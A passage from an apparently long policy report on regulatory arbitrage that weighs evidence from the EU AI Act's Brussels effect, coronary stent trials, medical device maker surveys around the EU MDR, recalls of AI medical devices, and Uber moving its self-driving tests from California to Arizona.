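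The fourth condition holds for consumers, who won't leave the EU to use a chatbot, but less well for suppliers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that some developers, especially smaller ones, might release products in other markets first and bear the cost of EU compliance later. That would shrink the EU market and weaken the Brussels effect.

Much then depends on whether a developer can cheaply vary its product by market. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits of the two strategies. Rearranged, their condition is that a firm already selling a compliant version in the EU will sell it elsewhere too if

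F + K > (R₂ − R₁) + (V₁ − V₂)

The left side is what the firm saves by having only one version, namely the fixed cost F of making a second version comply with other countries' rules and the cost K of maintaining two products. The right side is what the firm gives up, where R₁ is revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, R₂ is revenue there from a looser version, and V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs that grow with sales.

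K is high when the versions must diverge early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. A rule that changes the training data could force a developer to train two models. K is low when the difference comes at the end, as with a notice telling users they are talking to a machine. Tesla, for example, reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Developers can often add safety filters or extra training to a finished model, so many AI safeguards could also differ by market.

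Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, it has paid most of the cost of testing and would gain little by ignoring the results elsewhere. The Brussels effect is therefore more plausible for testing and documentation than for safeguards that annoy users or slow the product down.

The launch date is easier to vary than any of these, because a developer can keep the model unavailable in the EU for a few weeks. A developer could therefore follow European rules worldwide and still launch in Europe last. A late European launch isn't good evidence against the Brussels effect unless the version sold elsewhere is also less safe.

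### Firms and governments as players

Both predictions treat one side as fairly passive. In the race to the bottom, governments give way to firms, and in the Brussels effect, firms give way to the EU. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold instead describe regulation as a game in which each side anticipates the other's moves. A government first decides whether to regulate, and firms then comply or evade. The government tolerates evasion or steps up enforcement, and firms that still object can leave the market.

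The firm and the government each choose their early moves based on how they expect the game to end. If a firm expects tough enforcement and can't afford to leave, it will probably comply from the start. If the government thinks the firm really would leave, it may write weaker rules or overlook violations. Delaying a launch can help the firm because it shows voters what they would miss and costs less than leaving.

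When several countries regulate at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: separate national rules that firms can tolerate, international harmonisation, one jurisdiction imposing its rules on the rest, or fragmentation so severe that firms must build separate products or abandon markets. If governments let rules differ, they invite arbitrage, but if each insists on enforcing its own, they risk fragmentation. The underlying article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), suggests that groups of countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules, although competition between states pushes them towards isolation.

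Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, while Siegmann and Anderljung thought one was likely for parts of the AI Act. They disagree partly because Siegmann and Anderljung start from the cost of making two versions of a product, which has not changed much in principle, while Lancieri and colleagues give more weight to national security and industrial policy. Lancieri and colleagues also point to Apple and Meta, which delayed or withheld AI products in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty, but those cases may have more to do with data protection or competition law than with safety review. The game organises examples and is not fitted to data, so it can't be used to estimate how likely each result is.

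### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

Economists have much better data on medical devices. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. They used monthly prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain, as well as trial results they collected themselves.

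In an average month, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Every FDA-approved stent in the sample had gone on sale in Europe first. The average lead was 10 months, or 17 months for stents coated with a drug that limits scar tissue. Both leads are much shorter than the 36-month median for devices that needed a new premarket approval, probably because these stents were later versions of an established product.

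American approval required far more evidence than European approval. The median stent had been through trials with 1,313 patients when it entered the United States. Among stents with published trials, the median at European entry was 280 patients. The American trials took nine months longer in total, mainly because recruiting more patients took longer.

Grennan and Town also looked at the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which face similar requirements in Europe and the United States. On average, these balloons reached both markets at the same time. This is some of the best evidence that stents reached Europe earlier because of the difference in rules, since many other reasons to launch in Europe first would apply to balloons too.

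Of the stent products sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, though they made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. Grennan and Town attribute this to sales networks, because only the firms that entered the United States already had one there. That counts against the idea that most of the other firms were avoiding FDA review. Still, the cost of American trials may be one reason a small firm never builds an American sales force.

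### What European doctors did while US trials ran

European doctors could use a stent while its maker was still running the larger trial for the FDA, and they learned of interim results from conferences and journals. If those results were useful, the doctors' use of the stent should have changed as the trial went on.

Grennan and Town measured how many patients received a given stent for each patient who was examined but received none. For stents in US trials, this ratio typically rose about 2.7-fold between the first month and the 24th. Differences in use between these stents also narrowed by more than half, as one would expect if doctors were becoming surer of each one's quality. When the same stents later went on sale in the United States, their use stayed roughly flat, presumably because doctors already knew the trial results.

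Trial results could also be bad. A stent called CoStar did well in small early studies, and Johnson & Johnson bought the technology. CoStar then proved less effective than existing stents in the full trial, and its European market share collapsed.

For stents not in US trials, use rose about 1.6-fold and the differences narrowed only slightly. The contrast fits the idea that doctors learned from trials, but the gap in growth between the two European groups is only 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The fuller statistical model gives stronger support. In its estimates, trials provided a measurable amount of information each month, while ordinary use provided almost none because nobody was systematically recording how patients fared.

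The early months in a market with lighter review may therefore be worth less to a company than they seem. In the formula, π starts low and grows as evidence arrives. For example, a company can get permission to sell a poorly tested stent but find that few doctors want it.

### How Grennan and Town weigh information against delay

The model assumes that doctors dislike uncertainty. Leaving aside price and personal taste, a stent's value to a doctor is

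value = Q − (ρ/2) × σ²

where Q is its expected quality, ρ is the doctor's aversion to risk and σ² is the remaining uncertainty about quality. Trials reduce σ² according to

1/σ² = (information before testing) + (information from European testing) + T × (information per month of US-style trial)

where T is the number of months of trials beyond what Europe required. Each month adds the same amount of information, but the benefit shrinks. The standard deviation σ is 0.31 with no testing, 0.19 after European testing, 0.14 after a further 12 months and 0.12 after 24.

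Longer trials delay patients' access to new stents and cost companies an assumed $1.6 million a month, which may stop them from launching some products. Grennan and Town calculated one case in which this cost deters no companies and another in which it probably deters more than it would in reality, rather than fully modeling every company's decision.

In both cases, the best policy would have required 16 or 17 months of trials beyond the European minimum. This would have raised total surplus (patient benefits plus company profits) by 3.9% to 6.3% compared with European rules alone. Grennan and Town conclude that American policy was close to the optimum and that Europe required too little testing. The 17-month American lag for drug-coated stents matches the estimate almost exactly. The 10-month average for all stents fits less well, and is well below the optimum in the case where trial costs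 deter nobody.

Europe's actual loss was smaller, because its doctors learned from American trials for free. When Grennan and Town account for this, they estimate that more testing would have raised Europe's total surplus by only 1.0% to 2.7%, and the lower figure is not statistically different from zero. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe's surplus would have fallen by 6.4%. Europe's light review worked as well as it did partly because American review was strict, and a race to the bottom would have removed that benefit.

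### Whether the result carries beyond stents

The launch dates, trial sizes and patterns of use come from data, but the optimum comes from the model and depends on doctors' choices being a good guide to what benefits patients. The conclusion about the United States also assumes that doctors there value stents and learn about them in the same way as European doctors. The model leaves out any effect of longer trials on which stents companies invent.

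Grennan and Town measured the value of extra evidence that a stent works well, beyond the basic safety checks that both regions required. They did not study recalls, so their result and the higher recall rate among Europe-first devices support stricter review for different reasons.

The optimum depends heavily on the assumptions. If stents had varied half as much in quality, almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile. If they had varied twice as much, the best policy would have been 18 or 19 extra months of testing, and the gains would have roughly doubled. In their summary for the LSE's business blog, Grennan and Town warn against extrapolating carelessly from stents to other products.

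AI models differ from stents in ways that have opposing implications for when to launch. Developers can observe how people use a model from the first day, whereas stent makers learned almost nothing from ordinary use. In the economic model, if use after launch provided as much information as a trial at no extra cost, no additional testing before launch would be needed, and total surplus would be 15% to 18% higher than with testing before launch alone. This result favours launching AI models early and monitoring them closely.

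Specialists choose stents for their own patients, but an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Buyers' choices don't reflect that harm, and learning about it after launch may be too late. Nobody has estimated the quantities in this economic model for AI, and a 17-month trial could last longer than the AI model stays on the market.

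## Surveys of device makers before and after Europe tightened its rules

If lighter review was drawing device makers to Europe, some should have started launching elsewhere after the MDR made European review stricter in May 2021. Most of the evidence on whether they did comes from surveys of the makers, who would like easier approval wherever they sell. Trade associations ran or supported some of these surveys while lobbying to change the rules.

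### When makers preferred Europe

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) reports answers from 204 American companies about 213 products. The median company had 33 employees. A trade group for device makers and another for venture capital investors supported the study and recruited most of the participants. Makower ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. The study was meant to influence a review of the FDA's procedures then under way.

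For devices that needed premarket approval, companies reported an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval. An equivalent device took 11 months in Europe. About 85% of respondents found the European authorities highly or mostly predictable, but only 22% thought the same of the FDA.

FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010) reports the FDA's objection that the study "compared apples to oranges", because companies approach the agency earlier in a device's development than they approach European reviewers. The agency's own figure, which starts when the company files its application, was about nine months. Much of the difference was probably time spent on trials. Companies took nearly 14 months on average to get permission for a trial and another 21 months to run the main one. The 54 months is therefore a useful measure of what a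 company could postpone by launching first in Europe, which often didn't require those trials, but a poor measure of how slowly the FDA worked.

Only about 20% of the companies in the target group responded, and those with complaints had more reason to respond. However, Makower and colleagues report that some companies with complaints refused to take part because they feared retribution from the FDA. Some of the averages also come from very few companies. For example, the average of 31 months for 510(k) devices whose makers had talked to the FDA before applying is based on only 15 companies.

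The companies described different routes to a European launch. Some had applied in Europe and the United States at the same time and heard from the FDA later, which is not arbitrage. Others launched in Europe first so that sales there could pay for the American review, which is the mildest form of arbitrage if they delayed that review because of its cost. A few were setting up operations abroad and planning not to sell in the United States, which is closer to relocation and withholding.

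A 2011 Northwestern University survey, funded by the Institute for Health Technology Studies, asked device companies why they launched products outside the United States first. According to Today's Medical Developments, 76% of respondents' companies had done so in the previous three years. The high cost of American trials was the reason given by 22%, and another 14% cited quicker and easier regulation abroad. Even if both reasons count as regulatory arbitrage, they explain less than half of these launches.

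### The 2022 survey

Before the MDR applied, Daigle and Torsekar (2019), two staff members of the US International Trade Commission, expected it to weaken Europe's appeal. In *The EU Medical Device Regulation and the U.S. Medical Device Industry*, they cited estimates that a high-risk device took at most nine months to reach the European market and up to 30 months to reach the American one. They thought the MDR might eliminate Europe's speed advantage.

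By 2022, device makers seemed to prefer the United States. *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, describes a survey of just over 100 executives about 105 products. UCLA Biodesign, a university centre for health technology, ran the survey with help from the Boston Consulting Group. The US Economic Development Administration also supported the work, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

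In the survey, 89% of companies said they would prioritise US approval in future. Among those with a CE-marked product, 23% planned to seek approval in Japan and China before the EU. MedTech Dive reported that 22% of respondents called the EU's process for standard devices predictable, compared with 62% for the FDA's. The FDA's score in 2010 was 22%.

The sample was skewed toward the United States. All 105 products already had FDA clearance or approval, so a company that sold only in Europe could not be included. When Medtech Insight, a trade publication, pointed out that at least 90 of the respondents were American companies, Kwame Ulmer, one of the study's authors, conceded that selection bias might be a factor. Jennifer McCaney, another author, replied that almost half of the companies had experience with the CE mark, but this means more than half had none.

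But the respondents' nationality can't explain the whole reversal, because the companies in the 2010 survey were also American and had preferred Europe. The change between the surveys is therefore more informative than the 89% figure. However, the two samples may have contained quite different products. The 2010 companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device to market, while Ulmer put the figure in the later survey at roughly $5 million. Costs are unlikely to have fallen that far. Makower and colleagues thought their 2010 sample included disproportionately many new technologies that needed clinical data.

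The products in the 2022 survey received approval between 2010 and 2021, so the companies had little experience with the MDR in force. Their answers mainly show what they expected it to do.

### MedTech Europe's before-and-after question

For its *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), MedTech Europe, the main European trade association for device makers, surveyed 138 makers of medical devices in April 2024. Of these, 64 were large and 74 small or medium-sized, and together they had roughly 35–40% of the European market. MedTech Europe asked them where they had preferred to seek a device's first approval before the MDR applied, and where they preferred to seek it at the time of the survey.

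| Preferred place for first approval | Large companies, before | Large companies, after | Small and medium, before | Small and medium, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| United States | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |
| Britain | 2% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Elsewhere | 12% | 14% | 9% | 15% |

The association describes these as declines of 33% and 19% for the EU, but they are declines in percentage points. In relative terms, the EU lost almost half of the large companies that had preferred it (about 21) and a quarter of the smaller ones (about 14).

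The companies may have exaggerated the change, because they were recalling preferences from at least three years earlier in a survey by an association that was campaigning for reform. The survey could also understate the change, because 93% of the device makers in it had already moved at least some products to the MDR, and companies that had given up on Europe were mostly missing. In the association's 2022 survey, half of companies were making the EU a lower priority for launches, according to Medtech Insight's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles*.

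Smaller companies find compliance harder to afford, yet fewer of them turned away from Europe. MedTech Europe suggests that smaller makers of diagnostic tests may be less able to sell overseas. Coronary stent makers without an American sales network also stayed out of the American market.

A company that can't easily sell elsewhere may respond to stricter rules by developing fewer products. In the 2024 survey, 54% of small and medium-sized device makers said they had cut back on projects to develop new devices since the MDR applied, and 13% said they had expanded them. Among large companies, 48% had cut back and 19% had expanded. A device cancelled because of regulation is a loss, but it isn't arbitrage, since it doesn't launch anywhere. The size of the fall in development is also unclear, because more companies raised their research budgets than cut them.

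### Devices withdrawn from Europe

Companies have also removed existing products from the European market. In a study for the European Commission in 2023 and 2024, the consultancy EY surveyed 470 respondents online. *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 57% had reduced their range of devices because of the MDR and the parallel law on diagnostic tests. RAPS gives the share that had stopped making devices for the EU as 24% in one place and 17% in another.

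RAPS also reports that 69% of large companies had cut their product range, but only 13% of small and medium-sized ones. These shares would average 57% overall only if nearly four-fifths of the respondents were large, so the figures may come from different questions or groups.

A company is withholding a device if it stops selling it in Europe but keeps selling it elsewhere, but not if it retires an outdated product everywhere and blames the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Safety rules probably caused at least some of the withdrawals. Daigle and Torsekar reported in 2019 that many firms were considering withdrawing older devices because they feared the old test data would not meet the new standard and thought new data weren't worth collecting.

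The latest EU-commissioned survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), had 213 respondents, including 152 device makers. Only six of the 213 sold their products solely outside the EU, but this is weak evidence that few companies have left, because a company that had left would have little reason to answer a survey about EU certification. The first round had 658 respondents, so changes in the results between rounds may reflect differences in who replied.

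### Which reasons count as arbitrage

A company is engaging in arbitrage if it launches in the United States to avoid Europe's demands for clinical evidence and the American demands are lighter for its device. Half of the device makers in MedTech Europe's 2024 survey said at least one of their certificates had been significantly delayed or refused because a notified body challenged the clinical evaluation. These companies' most common obstacle was uncertainty about what evidence the notified body expected, so even they were objecting to more than the amount of evidence required.

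The shortage of notified bodies can give companies a separate reason to launch elsewhere. A company that does so to avoid a queue is looking for faster review, which may be just as strict. By September 2019 only five notified bodies could certify devices under the MDR, compared with about 60 under the old directives. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) that the number rose from 18 in 2020 to 50 in 2024. By then its members had received 20,935 applications and issued 9,683 certificates.

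MedTech Europe agreed in 2024 that finding a notified body was no longer a primary concern, but large companies still preferred the United States, so a shortage of notified bodies can't fully explain that preference. The notified body TÜV SÜD told the Commission that device makers increasingly cause the remaining delays by submitting documents late or incomplete, according to RAPS's *Medtech industry calls for major reforms to MDR and IVDR*. MedTech Europe acknowledged in *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024) that makers and notified bodies report significantly different certification times.

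Cost is harder to classify because avoiding the expense of proving that a device is safe counts as arbitrage, but much of the rest is administration, which would deter companies even if the safety requirements were lax. MedTech Europe's average figures for initial certification include about €313,000 in notified body fees and €3.9 million in staff costs, though the amounts vary widely. Assessing a device's technical documentation takes almost 22 months on average, and the notified body spends only about half of its time on the review itself.

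Companies also complain that the process is unpredictable. When MedTech Europe asked what would help most with the move to the MDR, 28 of 96 device makers mentioned clear and consistent requirements and 27 mentioned predictable timelines. Eighteen mentioned more capacity at notified bodies, and 18 mentioned more scope to rely on existing evidence. Of these requests, only the one about evidence comes close to asking for lighter review, although companies might not say openly that they want to prove less.

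Changes at the FDA also made the United States more attractive. Ulmer credited the agency with clarifying the de novo route, creating a programme for "breakthrough" devices and using industry fees to hire more staff. Extra staff make review faster without making it lighter. The breakthrough programme may make it both faster and lighter, since more than half of respondents in the 2022 survey thought it allowed more flexible study designs.

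McCaney explained the shift by saying that companies forced to choose will start with the larger market that pays more. That motive isn't regulatory arbitrage, and it can't explain the reversal by itself, because the United States was already the largest device market in 2010. The most likely explanation is that easier approval had made up for Europe's commercial disadvantages until the MDR removed much of that benefit. If so, companies now launching in the United States first may not be seeking lighter review, but their move is evidence that many had earlier chosen Europe because its review was lighter.

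Device makers' stated preferences are still a poor substitute for launch dates. A stronger test would compare when devices reached each market before and after 2021, and check whether those launched first in Europe still have more recalls. The recall comparison would need several years of follow-up, and even a device certified in the MDR's first month did not reach five years on the market until mid-2026.

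### The proposed revision of the MDR

The Commission proposed a revision of the MDR on 16 December 2025. The most discussed changes, listed in Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, would relax the risk classification of certain devices, end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, create a route for breakthrough devices and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. The proposal's stated objectives include less administrative work and better availability of devices for special patient groups, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

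Device makers had asked for some of this. In the consultation that preceded the proposal, Becton Dickinson, Siemens and Medtronic called for an end to five-year recertification. Becton Dickinson argued that recertification adds no real protection because notified bodies already audit companies and review changes to their devices.

The proposed revision fits the theory of a race to the bottom better than the tightening of 2021 did. Companies said they were taking launches elsewhere, and the Commission responded by proposing easier rules. Whether the revision would lighten safety review depends on the measure. Putting a device in a lower risk class can reduce the checks it faces before sale, but giving a notified body a deadline need not change what the maker has to prove. The Commission also wanted to prevent shortages of existing devices, so it might have proposed much of this even if no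 company had changed its launch order.

The reform is behind schedule. In March, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the expected adoption date. By early December, the European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that a parliamentary vote was due that month. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a final text before the changes become law.

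## AI medical devices: launch order and recalls

AI medical devices include software that marks possible tumours on a scan or warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Like heart valves, they need a CE mark in Europe and an FDA decision in the United States, so researchers can study their launch order and recalls in the same way. Before 2021, Europe's lighter review should have attracted makers of AI devices too. The effect should have been weaker, because few AI devices need premarket approval, the route where Europe and the United States differed most.

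### A lead of months

In *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) searched official databases, news articles and makers' websites for every machine-learning device approved in Europe or the United States between January 2015 and March 2020. They found 222 devices approved in the United States and 240 in Europe, including 124 approved in both.

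Of those 124 devices, 80 reached Europe first and 44 reached the United States first. The median European lead was 137 days among the 116 devices that went through 510(k) clearance. Adjusting for the maker's country and size, the medical specialty and the intended user raised that lead to 166 days. The adjusted figure is reported as a median, but the kind of regression described in the study normally estimates an average.

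The AI devices' lead of four or five months is short compared with the 36-month median that the 2016 cohort study found for devices needing a new premarket approval. *Approval Lag for Ablation Catheters* also found a long lead, with Europe approving 26 catheters a median of 25.5 months before the United States did. These catheters destroy small areas of heart tissue to treat irregular rhythms. But the AI lead is longer than the one-month lead the 2016 study found for 510(k) devices in general.

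Self-certification may explain some of that difference. Of the 240 European devices, 85 (35%) were in the lowest risk class, where makers certified their own products. A company could sell such a device in Europe as soon as its paperwork was ready, but in the US it had to wait for the FDA to review a 510(k) application. Muehlematter and colleagues suggest less rigorous European review as one possible reason for Europe's lead, but without application dates they could not separate its effect from that of FDA review time.

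The three AI devices with premarket approval reached the United States a median of 18 days before Europe, although they should have had the longest European lead. Three devices are too few to be strong evidence. The review route is also only a rough guide to risk, since the FDA cleared MammoScreen, a breast cancer detection program, through 510(k) after or while requiring premarket approval for products with similar uses.

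The 116 devices approved only in Europe and the 98 approved only in the United States are weak evidence that developers withheld devices from one market. About half of the European devices got their CE mark in 2019 or early 2020, so they had at most 15 months to reach the United States before the study ended. Company size mattered too, since large companies made 31% of the devices approved in both places but less than 10% of those approved in only one.

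### Eye scans and intensive care

The study period also excludes Europe's longest leads over the US, because a device that got its CE mark before 2015 could not count as a match. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) describes one such device, IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes. It got its CE mark in 2013 and its first FDA authorisation in 2018. EyeArt, which does the same job, got its CE mark in 2015 and FDA authorisation in 2020.

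IDx-DR's five-year lead in Europe resembles that of a high-risk implant more than that of other AI software. It was the first product of its kind, so it had to use the FDA's de novo route. All three eye-imaging programs that the FDA has authorised were tested in trials that enrolled new patients at several sites. Ong and colleagues report that several European approvals, by contrast, relied on existing data, even under the stricter MDR. European authorities don't publish the evidence behind a CE mark, so the European side of this comparison is less certain.

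Of the 36 eye-imaging programs in the review, 35 had approval in the EU, eight in Australia and three in the United States. The cost of American trials could explain much of this difference. Ong and colleagues note that American makers also have to persuade Medicare, the public insurer for older people, to pay for their software, which could explain much of it too. The FDA's breakthrough programme has not closed the gap, and they take this as a sign that the market may matter more than the rules.

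Intensive care shows the opposite pattern. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) found 36 AI devices for intensive care: 21 available only in the United States, nine only in the EU and six in both. The FDA had cleared 24 of the 27 devices available in the United States through 510(k), which may have made the American route easier than it was for the first eye-imaging programs. Part of the difference could also be because US devices were easier to find, since the FDA publishes a list of AI devices and the EU does not.

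### After Europe tightened its rules

All the approvals Muehlematter and colleagues counted came before the MDR applied, when Europe had the lighter review. A later article, *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, says of their figures that "this comparison is history".

The MDR ended self-certification for much of this software because its Rule 11 puts programs that inform diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, as *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help* explains. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* examined a register of 222 radiology products in 2024 and found that makers had placed 58 in the lowest class under the old directive, but only one in that class under the MDR.

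Fewer new products then reached Europe. Using the same register, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted 44 new radiology products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. They blame both the MDR and a saturated market in which investors had lost interest. The market can't have been saturated worldwide, because radiology entries on the FDA's list of AI devices rose from 692 in August 2024 to 1,038 in January 2026, though some entries are new versions of old products.

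The European fall is probably exaggerated. Makers had a good reason to certify software before May 2021, which would have raised the 2020 figure and lowered later ones. Products also seem to be added to the register late. The 2024 count found eight products for 2022, twice as many as the earlier count, although the two studies used somewhat different criteria.

A drop in European launches doesn't show that the same products launched first in the United States. In *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation*, about 42% of respondents with high-risk devices planned to launch outside the EU first. The researchers interviewed in Medtech Insight's *Device Makers Are Bucking Decades-Long Trend Of Launching Products In EU* thought the FDA had been especially successful with software. But these are plans and opinions, and no study appears to have matched European and American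 approval dates for AI devices across all specialties since 2021.

China puts all AI medical software in its strictest class, according to *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*. Seven devices had approval in both China and the United States, and the American approval usually came 8 to 14 months earlier. This is weak evidence that stricter review delays launches, because other factors could easily explain the order for so few devices.

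Europe may loosen its rules for medical software. The Commission's proposed revision of the MDR would keep software with limited impact on patients out of higher classes, RAPS reports. It would also exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which calls the change simplification rather than deregulation.

### Devices that reach the United States but not Australia

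Australia's regulator published its first list of AI medical devices in September 2025. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) compared it with the FDA's list as both stood on 5 January 2026. The American list had 1,357 entries and the Australian list had 125. The FDA often lists new versions of a product separately, but after the researchers merged repeat entries, the American list still had 1,063 and the Australian list 123.

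Of the 125 Australian entries, 71 had an American match. More than 90% of the products on the American list therefore seem to have no Australian counterpart. Of the 71 matched products, 56 appeared on the American list first and 15 on the Australian list first.

Companies may launch elsewhere first because Australia is a small market, so this pattern should not be read as flight from strict Australian review. Even Australian companies had more entries on the American list (25) than on their own country's (12). The Australian regulator can also accept an FDA or EU approval as evidence, so a company may save work by applying abroad first. In that case, the launch order results from the regulator's reliance on foreign approvals, not from an attempt to avoid review.

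Some of the apparent gaps may not be real. Low-risk devices that are exempt from FDA review can't appear on the American list, but a fifth of the Australian entries are in the lowest risk class, so some of the 54 unmatched Australian products may be on sale in the United States without an entry there. Australia's list may also miss devices because, apart from suppliers' declarations since March 2025, the regulator relies on searching for AI terms in product names and stated purposes. Rowe and colleagues warn that a listing date shows when a company got permission to sell a product, which may be well before doctors could buy it.

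### Recalls of AI devices in the United States

By the end of August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list (4.8%). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recalls were more common among devices whose public FDA documents reported no clinical performance study. The last column of the table gives the paper's estimates of one-year recall risk for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problem.

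| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Adjusted one-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one. After adjustment, their recall risk was only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39 (interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues count this as a higher risk because their model estimated at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a looser test than most medical studies use.

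Hardware may account for some of the raw difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 4.45. But the model may adjust too much, because it also controls for problems that users and makers reported after launch. If a fault goes undetected because a study is missing, and then leads to a recall, controlling for that fault hides part of the harm from the missing study.

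An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger link. It matched 950 devices to 182 recall events, which affected 60 of the devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). The study's model did not control for whether a device included hardware, which could explain the higher figure.

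Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. A simpler possibility is that publicly traded companies have more customers, who find more faults.

Even a device with a "clinical performance study" may have little evidence behind it. The data on the 903 devices come from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised and another 41 followed patients forward in time. At least 193 used existing data, and the documents for about half of the devices didn't give the study design. The recall figures therefore can't show how much a proper trial would help.

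### What it would take to repeat the 2016 comparison

Neither recall study recorded whether a device had launched in Europe first, so nobody has yet repeated the 2016 comparison for AI devices. The closest measure in the data is the applicant's home region, but a European company may well launch in the United States first. Makers had recalled 4.4% of devices from European applicants and 5.4% of devices from North American applicants.

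CE mark dates are now harder to get than information about safety problems. Ren and colleagues used a tool that collects safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries, and found 179 notices about 39 of the 903 devices. But Europe has no public list of AI devices with a CE mark, as Windecker and colleagues note.

The study would also have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of devices with a recall that it would need:

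recalled devices needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Here p is the share of devices that launched in Europe first, and HR is the hazard ratio the study should be able to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If p is 65%, as in the 2015–2020 data, and the true ratio is 2.9, as in the 2016 study, the study would need about 30 recalls. If 4.8% of devices are recalled, it would need roughly 630 devices approved in both places. The 124 that Muehlematter and colleagues found would yield about six recalls.

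If the true ratio were 2, the study would need about 71 recalled devices and nearly 1,500 in total, more than the FDA's whole list in January 2026. Longer follow-up would help, since about 8% of the devices Lee and colleagues studied had a recall within five years. But AI products change often, and the version on sale after five years may not be the one regulators first reviewed.

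## Self-driving vehicles and the choice between American states

American states largely decide whether companies may run self-driving vehicles on their roads, and their rules differ widely. By April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, according to a map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*. A company can avoid one state's review by trucking its fleet to another.

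California has stricter rules for self-driving cars than Arizona and Texas do. It has regulated testing since 2014. To get a permit, a company has to train its operators, test in controlled conditions first, and report crashes and the number of times the system disengages.

### Uber moves its cars to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber started a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that its cars were not autonomous under California's definition because a person sat in the driver's seat. Google, Ford and GM had got permits for their tests, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*.

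Uber's self-driving pilot in San Francisco lasted a week. A video showed one of the cars running a red light, and cyclists complained that the cars could not make a legal right turn across a bike lane. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona* reports that the department's director also offered to speed up a permit application. Less than a day after announcing the withdrawal, Uber was trucking the fleet to Arizona, which required only the registration that any car needs. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber and called California's laws "burdensome".

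This move is hard to explain without the difference in rules. Uber had warned that it might take its cars somewhere friendlier, and it left California when it could have applied for a permit that its rivals already held. But Uber was already working in Arizona, where it had been researching mapping with a university since 2015, and by March 2018 it was running self-driving cars in San Francisco again.

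### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

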